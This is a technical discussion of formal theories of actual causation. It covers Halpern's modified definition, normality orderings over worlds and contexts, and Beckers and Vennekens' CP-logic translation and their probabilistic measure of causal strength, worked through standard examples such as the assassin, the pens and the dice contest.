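- AC2, modified: there is a set W of variables and a value x′ for X such that, if w* stands for the actual values of the variables in W, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ.

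AC2(b) now holds automatically, so the definition needs no corresponding clause. Halpern's motivation is that we defend a causal claim by pointing to what actually happened. For example, to defend the claim that the assassin rather than the backup killed the victim, we point out that the backup did not in fact poison the drink.

But-for causes remain causes under the modified definition. In the dry forest, where either spark was enough, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause by itself, because the forest still burns if one is removed and the other keeps its actual value. Their conjunction is a cause, and Halpern calls each conjunct part of a cause. He proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the 2005 one.

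The stricter, modified definition resolves some cases that normality had handled badly. Suppose an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, the 2005 definition counts the flip as a cause of the arrival, since the train would have needed the flip if the left track had been blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock excluded this scenario as a witness because a blocked track is abnormal. Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that this reply fails when both tracks are actually blocked. The flip then counts as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, and the witness, a world with a clear left track, is more normal than the actual world. Under the modified definition, we may not block a clear track or clear a blocked one, so the flip is not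 a cause in either case.

Normality still has a use under the modified definition. The unneeded antidote alone is no longer a cause of the survival, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are. The witness for this conjunction is the world with poison and no antidote, which is incomparable in normality with the actual world, so the exclusion rule removes the conjunction too. Halpern writes that the Halpern–Hitchcock extension "applies without change" to this definition.

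### How the insurer's loss drops out

The wording of the extension applies without change, but it reverses the earlier result in *Regina v. Faulkner*. To show that the loss caused the suicide, we must now set LL to 0 and leave the match, the rum, the burnt ship and the insurance policy as they were. The witness is a world in which an insured ship burns and its insurer loses nothing. This world violates the equation LL = min(SD, LI), and no variable in it has a more typical value than in the actual world. By the default rule that variables typically obey their equations, the witness is strictly less normal than the actual world, so the loss is not a cause.

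The ignition of the rum and the destruction of the ship no longer count as causes, for the same reason. The match still does, because removing it violates no equation and makes the world more normal. So the account now counts the most remote event in the chain as a cause of the suicide, but none of the events in between.

The problem is general. Under the default rule, an event that other variables in the model fully determine can never be a cause by itself. If we change X and hold other variables at their actual values, everything upstream of X stays as it was, so the new value of X contradicts its equation. The variables downstream already followed their equations, so they cannot become more typical to make up for it. Extending the model backwards can therefore rule out more causes. If we add a variable for the darkness in the hold, and the darkness led the sailor to strike a match, the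 match also ceases to be a cause.

Even cases that the modified definition was built to handle are affected. The only witness for the assassin is now the world in which he holds back and the ready backup still does nothing. The default rule makes that world incomparable with the actual one, so the poisoning alone is no longer a cause. To use the witness in which the backup was never ready, we must change her readiness along with the assassin's act, which makes the poisoning and her readiness jointly a cause of the death. Her readiness is rightly not a cause under the 2005 definition, so Halpern's theorem that every part of a modified cause is a 2005 cause fails once we add normality to both definitions.

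Halpern found the same result in a well-known example of Lewis's. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it. The witness for Suzy is a world in which she doesn't throw and the accurate Billy throws but does not hit. Halpern observes that if this world is abnormal, the two throws together become the cause, "which seems inappropriate", but he answers that the world "does not seem so abnormal". In the staged poisoning, where the poison goes in only because the antidote is there, he excludes the antidote as a cause because its witness contradicts the story. A modeller can defend both judgments by considering what is typical for throwers and for poisoners, but the default rule cannot yield both.

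An exception to the default rule can make the insurer's loss count as a cause again. If insurers typically suffer no large losses, whatever happens to their ships, then LL = 0 is typical and the witness for the loss becomes more normal than the actual world. But the causes are still in the wrong order. The witness for the loss contains the match, the rum, the flammable material, the insurance and the instability. The witness for the match contains all of these except the match, and Lloyd's suffers no loss in it either, so the match ranks above the loss. Under the modified definition, a witness for a later event must keep the earlier events, so exempting the violated equation from the default rule cannot by itself make more distant causes rank lower.

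Hall's definition has the same difficulty. The suicide requires all five unusual conditions, so the only reduction in which it still happens is the actual context. Changing LL in that context gives, as before, a burnt, insured ship and no loss.

The modified definition can also fail to count something as a cause before normality is considered. In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader and an obedient henchman who both shoot a victim. Either shot would have killed, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Removing the leader's shot saves the victim, so it is a cause. Removing the henchman's shot does not, and the two shots together are not a minimal cause, so the henchman's shot is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable. The 2005 definition counts both shots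 as causes, because it lets us set the leader's shot to 0, and the victim's death then depends on the henchman's. Adding a normality order to the modified definition cannot restore that verdict, since the exclusion rule can only remove witnesses.

### Ranking contexts instead of worlds

Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, offers an alternative that places the normality order on contexts. Since the equations hold in every context, nothing in the order breaks one. Write Con(ψ) for the set of contexts in which ψ is true. The clause becomes:

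- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, and Con(X = x′ ∧ W = w ∧ ¬φ) ⪰ Con(X = x ∧ φ).

The first part still uses an intervention in the actual context. The second compares the circumstances that could have produced the witness's features naturally with those that could have produced the cause and the effect. Halpern compares sets by their most normal members and suggests that, in probabilistic terms, one context should count as more normal than another only if it is much more probable. The passages the review quotes from the book have the form given here, but the review's displayed formula puts the actual context u in both sets, which would leave the first set empty.

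The insurer's loss now counts as a cause again. The contexts without a loss or a suicide include a quiet voyage with no match and no rum, which is more normal than the actual context, the only one with both. The assassin also counts as a cause again, because the contexts in which neither he nor the backup poisons the drink include one in which the backup was never ready.

Rosenberg and Glymour deny that Suzy still counts as a cause under the clause, because if Billy's throw must keep its actual value, the bottle breaks in every context in which Suzy doesn't throw. However, W need only contain the variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Contexts in which nobody throws then qualify, and Suzy is a cause if those contexts are normal enough. The objection is stronger when Billy is replaced by a machine that almost always throws and almost always hits. Halpern replies that the machine's failure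 may be unlikely without being "all that abnormal", but this gives up the link between normality and probability that he had just proposed.

The clause does not help if no context can produce the witness. In another of Halpern's examples, A sets a switch, B sees it and sets hers the same way, and a light comes on because the switches match. Halpern thinks B's action caused the light to come on and A's did not. Each is a but-for cause once we hold the other switch fixed, but no context of the model has mismatched switches. Halpern therefore suggests comparing how much less normal each witness is than the actual world. Changing B's switch takes one intervention, whereas changing A's and holding B's in place takes two, so B is the better cause. Rosenberg and Glymour object that this penalises a witness for every variable we hold at its actual value, although holding variables fixed in this way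 is the central idea of the modified definition.

Ranking contexts also changes verdicts that were right under the earlier order. In the ship's chain, all four events now have the quiet voyage among their contexts, so they tie and causal strength no longer fades along the chain. In the wet forest, where the fire needed both sparks, the match and the lightning both have the quiet night among their contexts, so they tie even if arson is much worse than lightning. Anne and Bob also tie, however malicious Bob is.

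Rosenberg and Glymour think one should add up the probabilities of the contexts in each set, and doing so breaks these ties. Suppose the five unusual conditions in the ship's story are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. The probability of no match is then 0.9, of no ignition 0.99, of no burnt ship 0.999 and of no loss 0.9999, and in each case there is no suicide either. The nearer cause ranks higher once more. But these differences are small, and if "more normal" must mean "much more probable", the events are tied again.

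The new clause handles the dam that holds in heavy rain less well. Halpern and Hitchcock could count its holding as a cause of the dry town by treating a break as just as typical in such rain. The new clause compares a break in heavy rain with every context in which the dam holds and the town stays dry, including those with ordinary weather. Those contexts are more normal, so the dam's holding is not a cause, however likely it was to break. Rosenberg and Glymour also report an informal version of the clause, which compares the witness contexts only with the actual context. Halpern and Hitchcock's reply still works on that version.

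### Newer definitions

Later definitions differ in whether they supply a witness. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Rafael Pass count A as a cause of B if, for some true statement C, B would be false if A were false and C still true. Within causal models this agrees with the modified definition, but it also works with backtracking counterfactuals, in which changing an event may change what came before it. The insurer could then avoid its loss because the ship never burned, and the witness would break no equation. This handles the loss much as an order on contexts does, but the choice among possible pasts depends on the theory of counterfactuals one adopts.

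*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) defines actual causation as counterfactual dependence in some structural simplification of the model. Removing the cause in the simplified model gives a candidate witness, whose normality the Halpern–Hitchcock account can then assess. The modeller would still have to decide whether a world that obeys the simplified model but violates the original should count as breaking an equation.

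For Andreas and Guenther (2022), causation is production. They remove information from the model until it no longer determines whether the effect occurs, and they count c as a cause of e if adding c then makes e true. Their test includes no world in which neither the cause nor the effect occurs, so the exclusion rule and the ranking by best witness cannot be applied. One could still ask how normal the remaining information is, but that would be a different account of normality and would need its own justification.

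## Translating the account into probabilities and norms

Professor Smith's taking a pen is usual for faculty members but against the rules, and Halpern and Hitchcock use a single normality order to express both facts. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object that Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish what is usual from what is right but rank worlds only once. They also object that the account expresses frequency through an order, although probability is the standard tool for it. Beckers (2016), in his doctoral thesis, *Actual Causation*, adds that Halpern and Hitchcock present their approach as general but develop it only for the 2005 definition of cause.

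In *A general framework for defining and extending actual causation using CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2016) respond by restating the account in a probabilistic language and then revising it so that causes come in degrees and no exclusion rule is needed. They argue that the restatement gives the same verdicts as the original, and they say that it makes the improvement possible. However, to write the account in this language, a modeller has to settle several questions that Halpern and Hitchcock leave open, and the proof of equivalence covers only part of what Halpern and Hitchcock do with their account.

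### The pens as causal laws

CP-logic, short for causal probabilistic logic, is a formal language that Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), in *CP-logic*, developed for writing down causal laws with uncertain effects. A law has its possible effects on the left of an arrow, each with a probability, and their cause on the right. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that nothing happens. A set of laws is a theory. The theory for the pens has three:

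(Prof : 0.7) ←
(Assistant : 0.8) ←
NoPens ← Prof ∧ Assistant

Prof means that the professor takes a pen, Assistant that the assistant does, and NoPens that the receptionist has none left. The first two arrows have nothing to their right because the model doesn't include what leads either person to take a pen. These two laws serve the same purpose as the exogenous variables in a causal model. The third law has no number because its effect is certain. In the story, both people typically take pens, so Beckers and Vennekens chose probabilities above 0.5.

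At the start everything is false, so nobody has taken a pen and the desk still has some. The laws then apply one at a time, each at most once, and each time one of the possible outcomes occurs. A probability tree shows the ways this can go, and each path through it is a story. One multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of the story:

| Professor | Assistant | Pens run out | Probability |
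|---|---|---|---|
| takes a pen | takes a pen | yes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| takes a pen | does not | no | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| does not | takes a pen | no | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| does not | does not | no | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

The first row shows what actually happened. The professor could also come second in the tree, since Vennekens and colleagues proved that all the trees for a given theory assign the same probabilities to the final outcomes. If a law applies only when something doesn't happen, it can't apply until that thing has become impossible. For example, a backup who poisons a drink only if the assassin doesn't can act only once the assassin can no longer poison it.

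Vennekens (2011) argued in *Actual Causation in CP-logic* that CP-logic suits actual causation because it represents how events unfold and distinguishes default values from deviant ones. A variable's default value here is just the value it has until a law changes it. The professor's taking a pen is therefore deviant, even though its probability of 0.7 makes it typical in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense.

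To intervene so that the professor takes no pen, we delete Prof from the left side of every law. To make him take one, we add the law Prof ← with no number. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) proves that this treatment of counterfactuals gives the same probabilities as Pearl's for a class of theories that includes those without causal loops, such as this one.

### Which laws to hold fixed

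To apply the but-for test, we first replace each law that applied in the actual story with its actual outcome. Both people then certainly take a pen. If we delete either Prof or Assistant, the pens no longer run out, so both actions are causes.

This procedure has the same weakness as the but-for test when there are backup causes. Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, therefore let a definition hold "intrinsic" laws at their actual outcomes, remove "irrelevant" laws, and leave the rest with their original probabilities. We then delete the candidate cause C and calculate the probability that the effect E does not occur. If that probability is above zero, C is an actual cause of E.

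The probability need not be 1, because some laws have no actual outcome to hold fixed. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's meal, and the victim dies just before dessert. A murderer had poisoned the dessert, which he does with probability m. If the assassin had failed, a backup would have poisoned the meal with probability r. Since the assassin did not fail, the backup never had to decide, and there is no fact about what she chose. Four definitions give four values for the assassin:

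| Definition | Laws held at their actual outcomes | Laws removed | Probability that the victim lives without the assassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | all that applied | none | 0 |
| Hall's 2007 definition, as translated | only those essential to the case | none | (1 − r)(1 − m) |
| Beckers and Vennekens's 2012 definition | all that applied | those that had not applied by the time of death but still could have | 1 − r |
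| Hall's "production" | all that applied | those that did not apply before the death or added nothing | 1 |

Beckers and Vennekens use the second definition to translate Halpern and Hitchcock's account. It removes no laws. A law with several possible outcomes is intrinsic if it applied in the actual story and none of its other outcomes could lead to a story where C and E both still occur and nothing new happens. The assassin's law is intrinsic, because C would not occur under any other outcome. The murderer's law is not intrinsic, because if he had left the dessert alone, the assassin would still have poisoned the meal, the victim would still have died and nothing new would have happened. The murderer's choice is therefore open again, with probability m.

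In the pens theory, the professor's and the assistant's laws are both intrinsic, because the pens run out only if both people take one. Both get the value 1, so this definition cannot explain why people blame the professor far more than the assistant.

### Deleting less normal outcomes

The CP-logic counterpart of the exclusion rule is a smaller theory whose stories are exactly those at least as normal as the actual story. Beckers and Vennekens call this theory the normal refinement and build it in two steps, one using frequencies and the other using norms.

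To account for frequencies, we take each law that applied in the actual story and delete every outcome strictly less probable than the one that occurred. The professor took a pen with probability 0.7, so we delete his leaving it, which had probability 0.3. We then divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so 0.7 becomes 0.7/0.7 = 1. The assistant's law changes in the same way, and both people now take a pen with probability 1. A law that never applied, like the backup's, has no actual outcome to compare against, so we instead delete any of its effects that did not occur in the actual story and have a probability below 0.5.

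On frequencies alone, neither the professor nor the assistant caused the shortage, because no remaining story has either of them leaving the pens alone.

The deletion works law by law, without comparing the probabilities of whole stories. This matters in the case of the unneeded antidote. Let poison and antidote each have a probability of 0.1. The actual story, antidote without poison, has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and so does the witness, poison without antidote. If we compared whole stories, the two would tie, the witness would pass, and the antidote would count as a cause of the survival under the 2005 definition. Deleting law by law excludes the witness because it removes poison, which was less probable than its absence. The procedure therefore also excludes worlds that Halpern and Hitchcock would call incomparable with the actual one, even though any two probabilities can be compared.

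### Norms in braces

To express a rule, Beckers and Vennekens write a second probability in braces after the first:

(Prof : 0.7 {p}) ←

Here p is a small number such as 0.01. The 0.7 still describes what professors do and is unaffected by the number in braces, which describes what they ought to do. Replacing each ordinary probability with the one in braces, if there is one, gives what Beckers and Vennekens call the normative refinement. Deleting the less probable outcomes after this replacement gives the normal refinement.

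After the replacement, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.01 and leaves it with probability 0.99. He actually took one, and leaving it is not less probable than that, so both outcomes remain. The assistant's law has no norm, so it keeps its 0.8 and loses the outcome in which the assistant takes nothing. The normal refinement is

(Prof : p) ←
Assistant ←
NoPens ← Prof ∧ Assistant

The order of the two steps matters, as Beckers shows with a professor who obeys the rule and takes no pen. If we replace first, taking a pen has probability 0.01 and leaving it has 0.99, so we delete the outcome in which he takes one. If we delete first, the probabilities are 0.7 for taking a pen and 0.3 for leaving it, so we keep that outcome. A story in which he breaks the rule would then count as no less normal than one in which he obeys it.

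Beckers attributes the chosen order to an implicit assumption by Halpern and Hitchcock that norms take priority over frequencies. Their treatment of the pens needs that assumption, but their general account also lets a modeller leave Smith's two options unranked, in which case he does not count as a cause of the shortage. The translation can give that result only by leaving out the norm.

### The verdicts on the professor and the assistant

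The refinement needs one more adjustment before it can give verdicts, because an intervention that deletes Prof from the theory would also delete the information about how normal it is for the professor to leave the pen. Beckers and Vennekens therefore keep the candidate cause's law in refined form, hold the other intrinsic laws at their actual outcomes, and calculate the probability that neither the cause nor the effect occurs. C is a cause of E if that probability is above zero.

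For the assistant, the refined law is Assistant ←, with no alternative. The probability that the assistant takes no pen and the receptionist has one is therefore 0, so the assistant is not a cause. For the professor, the refined law is (Prof : p) ←, and the assistant certainly takes a pen. If the professor takes no pen, the pens do not run out, so the probability that he takes none and the receptionist has one is 1 − p, or 0.99 if p is 0.01.

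Beckers and Vennekens (2015) print this value as q, their general symbol for the probability in braces. This must be a slip. A strict rule makes that probability small, so the professor would be a very weak cause, but they call him a strong one. Beckers gives the value as 1 − p in his thesis.

The professor counts as a cause only because p replaces 0.7. Without the norm, his value is 0, like the assistant's, and nobody counts as a cause of the shortage. The assistant's value is 0 with or without the norm, so the translation cannot explain why the assistant's rating rose once the rule was removed. The original account with these typical values cannot explain it either.

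The assistant's value depends sharply on a number that Beckers and Vennekens chose freely:

| Probability that the assistant takes a pen | Outcome "takes none" | Assistant's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | deleted | 0 |
| 0.51 | deleted | 0 |
| 0.5 | kept | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | kept | 0.8 |

These rows cover three readings, in which taking a pen is more typical for an assistant than leaving it, equally typical, or less typical. Raising the probability that the assistant takes a pen from 0.5 to 0.51 removes the assistant from the list of causes. This jump comes from the exclusion rule, which the translation reproduces and Beckers and Vennekens's revised definition drops.

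Separate numbers for habits and rules make it possible to record cases that a single order blurs, such as the neighbour who promised to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. If W means that she waters them, her law might be

(W : 0.1 {0.95}) ←

and a reliable neighbour's law (W : 0.9 {0.95}) ←. But the normative refinement turns both into (W : 0.95) ←, so if either neighbour fails to water the flowers, her omission has a value of 0.95 as a cause of their death. Halpern and Hitchcock guessed that people would find the unreliable neighbour less of a cause. The translation cannot express that difference, because it discards the frequency wherever there is a norm. The theory keeps habit and rule apart, but each verdict uses only one of them for each law.

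### What the proof of equivalence assumes

According to Beckers and Vennekens's Theorem 1, given an extended causal model and a context, C is a cause of E on Halpern and Hitchcock's account if and only if it is a cause of E in the CP-logic theory and story derived from them. The theorem does not cover the ranking of causes by their best witnesses, which can differ between the two approaches. In the example of a laboratory chamber that normally has no oxygen, neither the match nor the oxygen is the better cause on Halpern and Hitchcock's account, because their witnesses are incomparable. In the CP-logic version, if a lit match has probability 0.01 and oxygen 0.05, their values are 0.99 and 0.95, so the match is the better cause.

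The proof relies on the lemma that a world is at least as normal as the actual one exactly when some story of the normal refinement ends in it. If the lemma holds, the exclusion rule and the deletions allow the same witnesses. The proof also needs several assumptions.

Beckers and Vennekens assume that every variable has two values, and that it either depends directly on the exogenous variables or follows with certainty from other endogenous ones. They say Halpern and Hitchcock observe the same restriction, but Halpern and Hitchcock use a three-valued variable for the second bodyguard's intentions and let what is typical for the dam depend on the rain. The translation gives a variable like the dam a single probability, regardless of the rain.

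The appendix also assumes that the underlying definition of cause selects the same alternative worlds in both languages. Beckers and Vennekens show this for Hall's definitions, though the 2007 version is guaranteed to match only in what they call simple stories, which include the standard examples. They do not show it for the 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use. The choice of definition affects verdicts. In the story of the burnt ship, the insurer's loss is the best cause of the executive's suicide under the 2005 definition. Beckers and Vennekens's working definition keeps the actual circumstances fixed, as Hall's original does, so the loss follows with certainty and its value as a cause is 0.

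The probabilities that express norms must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the rule against taking pens were written as a probability of 0 in braces, the normal refinement would contain no story in which the professor takes one, so it would exclude the actual story. In Halpern and Hitchcock's order, by contrast, every world is at least as normal as itself. The restriction matters little, since a modeller can set the probability as close to 0 as she likes. Beckers and Vennekens drop it in their revised definition.

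The most important assumption is about the normality order. The proof starts with a world w that is at least as normal as the actual world. Since the actual world obeys the equations, Beckers and Vennekens infer that w does too, and that each variable's value in w is at least as typical as its actual value. Both inferences are correct if the order comes only from Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline. Under that guideline, breaking an equation is atypical, so a world that breaks one is either less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it.

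Halpern and Hitchcock also allow special reasons for ranking worlds. For example, a modeller may rank a quiet night above one with both a permitted campfire and arson. If the campfire has probability 0.8 and the arson 0.01, the normal refinement deletes the outcome without a campfire, so no remaining story ends in the quiet night, even though it is more normal than the actual night. Beckers and Vennekens translate "X is more typical than Y" into an order between probabilities, but that order does not affect which stories remain, because the deletions compare only outcomes of the same law.

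Beckers and Vennekens' summary of the account also leaves out the exceptions to the default rule that variables typically obey their equations. These exceptions matter in one of the account's central examples.

### The backup who breaks her equation

In the example of the assassin with a backup, when the model has no variable for the backup's readiness, the witness for the assassin's poisoning is a world in which nobody poisons the drink. This world violates the backup's equation, B = 1 − A, but Halpern and Hitchcock still rank it above the actual world.

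In CP-logic, with A for the assassin's poisoning, B for the backup's, D for the death and a probability of 0.1 for the assassin's act, the laws are

(A : 0.1) ←
B ← ¬A
D ← A
D ← B

The normal refinement leaves all four laws unchanged. The assassin's restraint stays because its probability, 0.9, is higher than that of what he did. The other laws are certain, so they have no alternatives to delete. There are only two stories, one in which the assassin poisons the drink and one in which the backup does, and the victim dies in both. The witness that Halpern and Hitchcock rank above the actual world is not one of them, so the lemma fails for their own order. Changing the probability of A would not help, because the translation turns the equation for B into a law without exceptions.

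The verdict changes as well. With Beckers and Vennekens's working definition, the probability that the assassin holds back and the victim lives is 0, so the assassin is not a cause. The normality order is not the only reason, since that definition already fails to count him as a cause in this model before normality is considered. But the theorem still fails if the working definition is replaced with one that counts him. Hall's "production" removes the law B ← ¬A, because it never applied, and the assassin's value becomes 0.9. That agrees with Halpern and Hitchcock's verdict here, but the value would still be 0.9 for a modeller who follows the default rule and treats the backup's inaction as a breach of her equation. On that order the witness is incomparable with the actual world, so the assassin would not be a cause on Halpern and Hitchcock's account.

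This second mismatch reveals a gap in the proof, where Beckers and Vennekens infer that any story of the theory they use to test a candidate cause is also a story of the normal refinement of the full theory. The inference holds if the two theories contain the same laws, as they do under the working definition. It can fail if the underlying definition removes a law, because the full theory may then force an event, such as the backup's poisoning, that the reduced theory leaves out.

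Adding a variable for the backup's readiness restores the agreement in this case. Let R mean that she is ready, with probability 0.1, and let her law be B ← R ∧ ¬A. The normal refinement now includes a story in which she was never ready and the assassin holds back, and this witness violates no equation. Both laws are open under the working definition, so the assassin's value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

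If Halpern and Hitchcock's conjecture that new variables can always remove such exceptions is right, the theorem might apply more widely than its assumptions suggest, at least where two-valued variables are enough or the proof extends to variables with more values. It seems the proof would extend to the staged poisoning. CP-logic can give the second bodyguard's intentions a law with several outcomes, for example 0.09 for deceitful, 0.01 for murderous and the remainder for benign. He was actually deceitful, so the refinement deletes the murderous outcome, and with it the only lawful way for poison to enter a drink without the antidote. The antidote is then not a cause, as Halpern and Hitchcock conclude. The backup's readiness is a plausible fact about her, but where no such fact is available, the equivalence would hold only for a model with an invented variable, not for the original model.

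## Replacing the exclusion rule with degrees of causal strength

Once normality is a probability, we can give less weight to a witness that is less normal than the actual world instead of discarding it. Beckers and Vennekens want their translation of Halpern and Hitchcock's account to make this possible. They move from the translation to their preferred definition in steps, each of which answers a case that the translated account gets wrong. In his thesis, Beckers keeps all the steps and gives each a numbered definition.

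### A generator that starts when the power fails

The first counterexample is a theory with four laws:

(A : 0.1) ←
C ← A
E ← C
E ← ¬A

Beckers and Vennekens give no story for the example, but a backup generator fits. The power fails (A), the generator starts (C) and the lights are on (E). If the generator had not started, the lights would have gone out, so C is a but-for cause of E. Beckers and Vennekens consider it a strong cause because C happens only one time in ten.

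The translated account measures how probable it is that neither C nor E occurs in a story that obeys the laws. Here the value is 0, because the generator lawfully stays off only when there is no power cut, and then the lights are on anyway.

The original account has the same problem under its default rule. The only witness is a night with a power cut, an idle generator and no light. The generator violates its equation in that witness, and no variable has a more typical value than it actually has, so the witness is strictly less normal than the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock could make an exception and treat an idle generator as typical even during a power cut, as they treat an idle backup assassin as typical even when the first assassin holds back. The exception is harder to defend here, since people buy generators to start when the power fails.

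Beckers and Vennekens instead separate two questions that the translated account had merged. One is whether E would fail if an intervention removed C, and the other is how normal it is for C to be absent. They multiply the answers:

P₁(¬E | do(¬C)) × P₂(¬C)

Here do(¬C) is the intervention that removes C. P₁ is the probability in the theory used to test C, where the intrinsic laws have their actual outcomes and any irrelevant laws are removed. P₂ is the probability in the full theory. At this stage both still use the normal refinement, which leaves out outcomes less probable than the actual ones. For the generator, P₁ is 1, because the power cut is held fixed and the lights go out. P₂ is 0.9, because there is usually no power cut to make the generator start. The product is 0.9.

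By their Theorem 2, the old and new formulas agree if C's own law leaves its outcome to chance or if C is present in every story of the normal refinement. In the first case, nothing else in the model influences C, so learning that C is absent has the same implications for E as removing it by intervention. In the second, both formulas give 0. The change therefore matters only when other events in the model determine whether C happens and C could normally have been absent.

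The middle links of a causal chain meet that condition. In the story of the burnt ship and the executive's suicide, the translated account gave the insurer's loss the value 0. If each unusual condition has a probability of 0.1, the revised formula gives the links the same values as Rosenberg and Glymour's sums over contexts, from 0.9 for the match to 0.9999 for the loss. All four events count as strong causes, so the revised formula hardly explains why people hesitate to trace the suicide back to the match.

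### A car won on the first throw

In the second counterexample, a contestant throws a ten-sided die and wins a car if it lands on 1. Otherwise, she gets 100 more throws and wins only if none lands on 1. Her first throw lands on 1. It is hard to deny that this throw caused her to win, since her chance of winning if it had not landed on 1 was 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

This does not hold under the translated account, even with intervention. The laws for the later throws never applied, and landing on 1 has a probability below 0.5, so the normal refinement deletes that outcome from each of those laws. In the theory that remains, no later throw can land on 1 and the contestant would have won anyway, so P₁ is 0.

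Beckers and Vennekens respond by no longer deleting outcomes from the theory behind P₁. The later throws then have their real probabilities again, so P₁ becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99997, and the first throw has a value of about 0.9.

This number is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of losing. The first throw might have missed and the second landed on 1, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Or the 1 might have come on the third throw, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and so on through the extra throws. The total is 0.89998. The most probable witness contributes only 0.09, so if a cause's strength were the probability of its best witness, the throw that practically decided the contest would be a weak cause.

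Suppose the first throw wins on a 6 or lower, while the rules for the later throws stay the same. The contestant throws low and wins. Her throw had a probability of 0.6, so the normal refinement deletes the alternative, P₂ is 0 and the throw is not a cause. This is the familiar result that typical events don't count as causes. Beckers and Vennekens call it counterintuitive and stop deleting outcomes from the theory behind P₂ as well. The value is then 0.4, lower than in the previous example because winning on the first throw is less surprising here.

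### The final definition

With both deletions gone, C is an actual cause of E if both occurred and

P₁(¬E | do(¬C)) × P₂(¬C) > 0,

where each law that carries a norm uses the probability in braces and every other law uses its ordinary one. The product is the strength of the cause. Each counterexample forces a different step, as one can see by applying the steps one after another:

| Candidate cause | Translated account | Intervention added | No deletions in P₁ | No deletions in P₂ (final) |
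|---|---|---|---|---|
| generator starts | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| first throw, wins on 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| first throw, wins on 6 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| professor takes a pen (p = 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| assistant takes a pen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the last two rows, p is again the small probability representing the rule against the professor taking a pen, and the assistant takes one with probability 0.8.

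### Identical dice

Beckers and Vennekens present the contests as problems for Halpern and Hitchcock too. For the contest won on a 1, they argue that any world in which the first throw misses and the contestant loses contains a later 1, and is therefore less normal than the actual world. This does not follow from Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline, because the actual world also contains an atypical 1, on the first throw. Each world is more typical than the other on one throw, so the two are incomparable under the guideline.

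A witness that is incomparable in normality with the actual world still fails the exclusion rule, so by default the first throw is not a cause. But Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline allows for special considerations, and their example is a statement that compares the typicality of different variables. They use such statements to rank Bob's carelessness, Anne's negligence and Bob's malice, and then compare worlds that each contain one of these faults. The comparison is easier with identical dice, because a 1 on the second throw is exactly as atypical as a 1 on the first. The actual world and the witness then each contain one atypical value, so they are equally normal, the witness passes the exclusion rule, and the first throw is a cause.

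A modeller could deny that the witness and the actual world are equally normal. The actual world has probability 0.1, because nobody makes a second throw and only one improbable event is needed. The witness has probability 0.09, because it requires a miss as well as a later 1. If "at least as normal" meant "at least as probable", the witness would fail by one percentage point. But nothing in Halpern and Hitchcock's account requires an order that fine, and a rule that depended on such a small difference would be hard to defend.

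The contest therefore counts mainly against the translation. The translation compares outcomes only within a single law, so it cannot use the fact that the dice are alike. The theorem that the translation matches the original does not cover the contest, because each later throw is a chance event that happens only if the earlier throws missed.

The choice of variables also matters. We could replace the 100 later throws with a single variable for whether a 1 turns up among them. A 1 is almost certain if those throws take place, so it is typical. The witness is then a world where the first throw misses and a 1 turns up later. Both events are typical, so this world is more normal than the actual one. The original account therefore counts the first throw as a cause, and even the translated account gives it a causal strength of 0.9. The final definition gives 0.9 however we describe the later throws,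 which is the best argument for adding up witnesses.

Ranking causes by their best witnesses lacks this stability, but the complaint that it makes the first throw "a very minor cause" goes too far. Halpern and Hitchcock do not assign numbers to witnesses. They rank causes against one another, and the first throw has no rival. They also could not easily add witnesses up. Their companion paper defines a counterpart of addition for plausibility values, which gives the plausibility of a set of worlds from those of its parts. For ranking functions, however, they note that this operation is the minimum, so a hundred equally normal witnesses rank no higher than one. Many poor witnesses can therefore make a good cause only if their values add as probabilities do.

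The second contest is a problem for the original account. If the first throw wins on a 6 or lower, its actual value is its typical one, and every losing world has an atypical first throw as well as an atypical later one. Every witness is therefore strictly less normal than the actual world, however alike the dice are. Grouping the later throws into one variable removes the later atypical value, but the first throw is still atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock would have to either deny that the throw caused the win, or group the later throws and also treat high and low throws as equally typical.

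### The pens again

For both the professor and the assistant, P₁ is 1, since the pens would not have run out if either had not taken one. P₂ is the probability of leaving the pen, which is 1 − p for the professor under the norm and 0.2 for the assistant. The assistant, whom the translated account excluded, is now a weak cause. This seems to fit the original experiment, in which participants on average disagreed that the assistant caused the problem but did not reject the claim completely. The jump at one half also disappears. If the assistant takes a pen with probability 0.5, the value is 0.5, and at 0.51 it is 0.49.

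The definition does less well when we remove the rule. The professor's value falls from 0.99 to 0.3, just as his rating fell in the repeated experiment. The assistant's rating rose by about a point, but the assistant's value stays at 0.2. It cannot change, because P₂ concerns only the assistant's own action and P₁ holds the professor's action fixed at what he actually did, however wrong or unusual that was. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by best witnesses was meant to capture this comparison between people.

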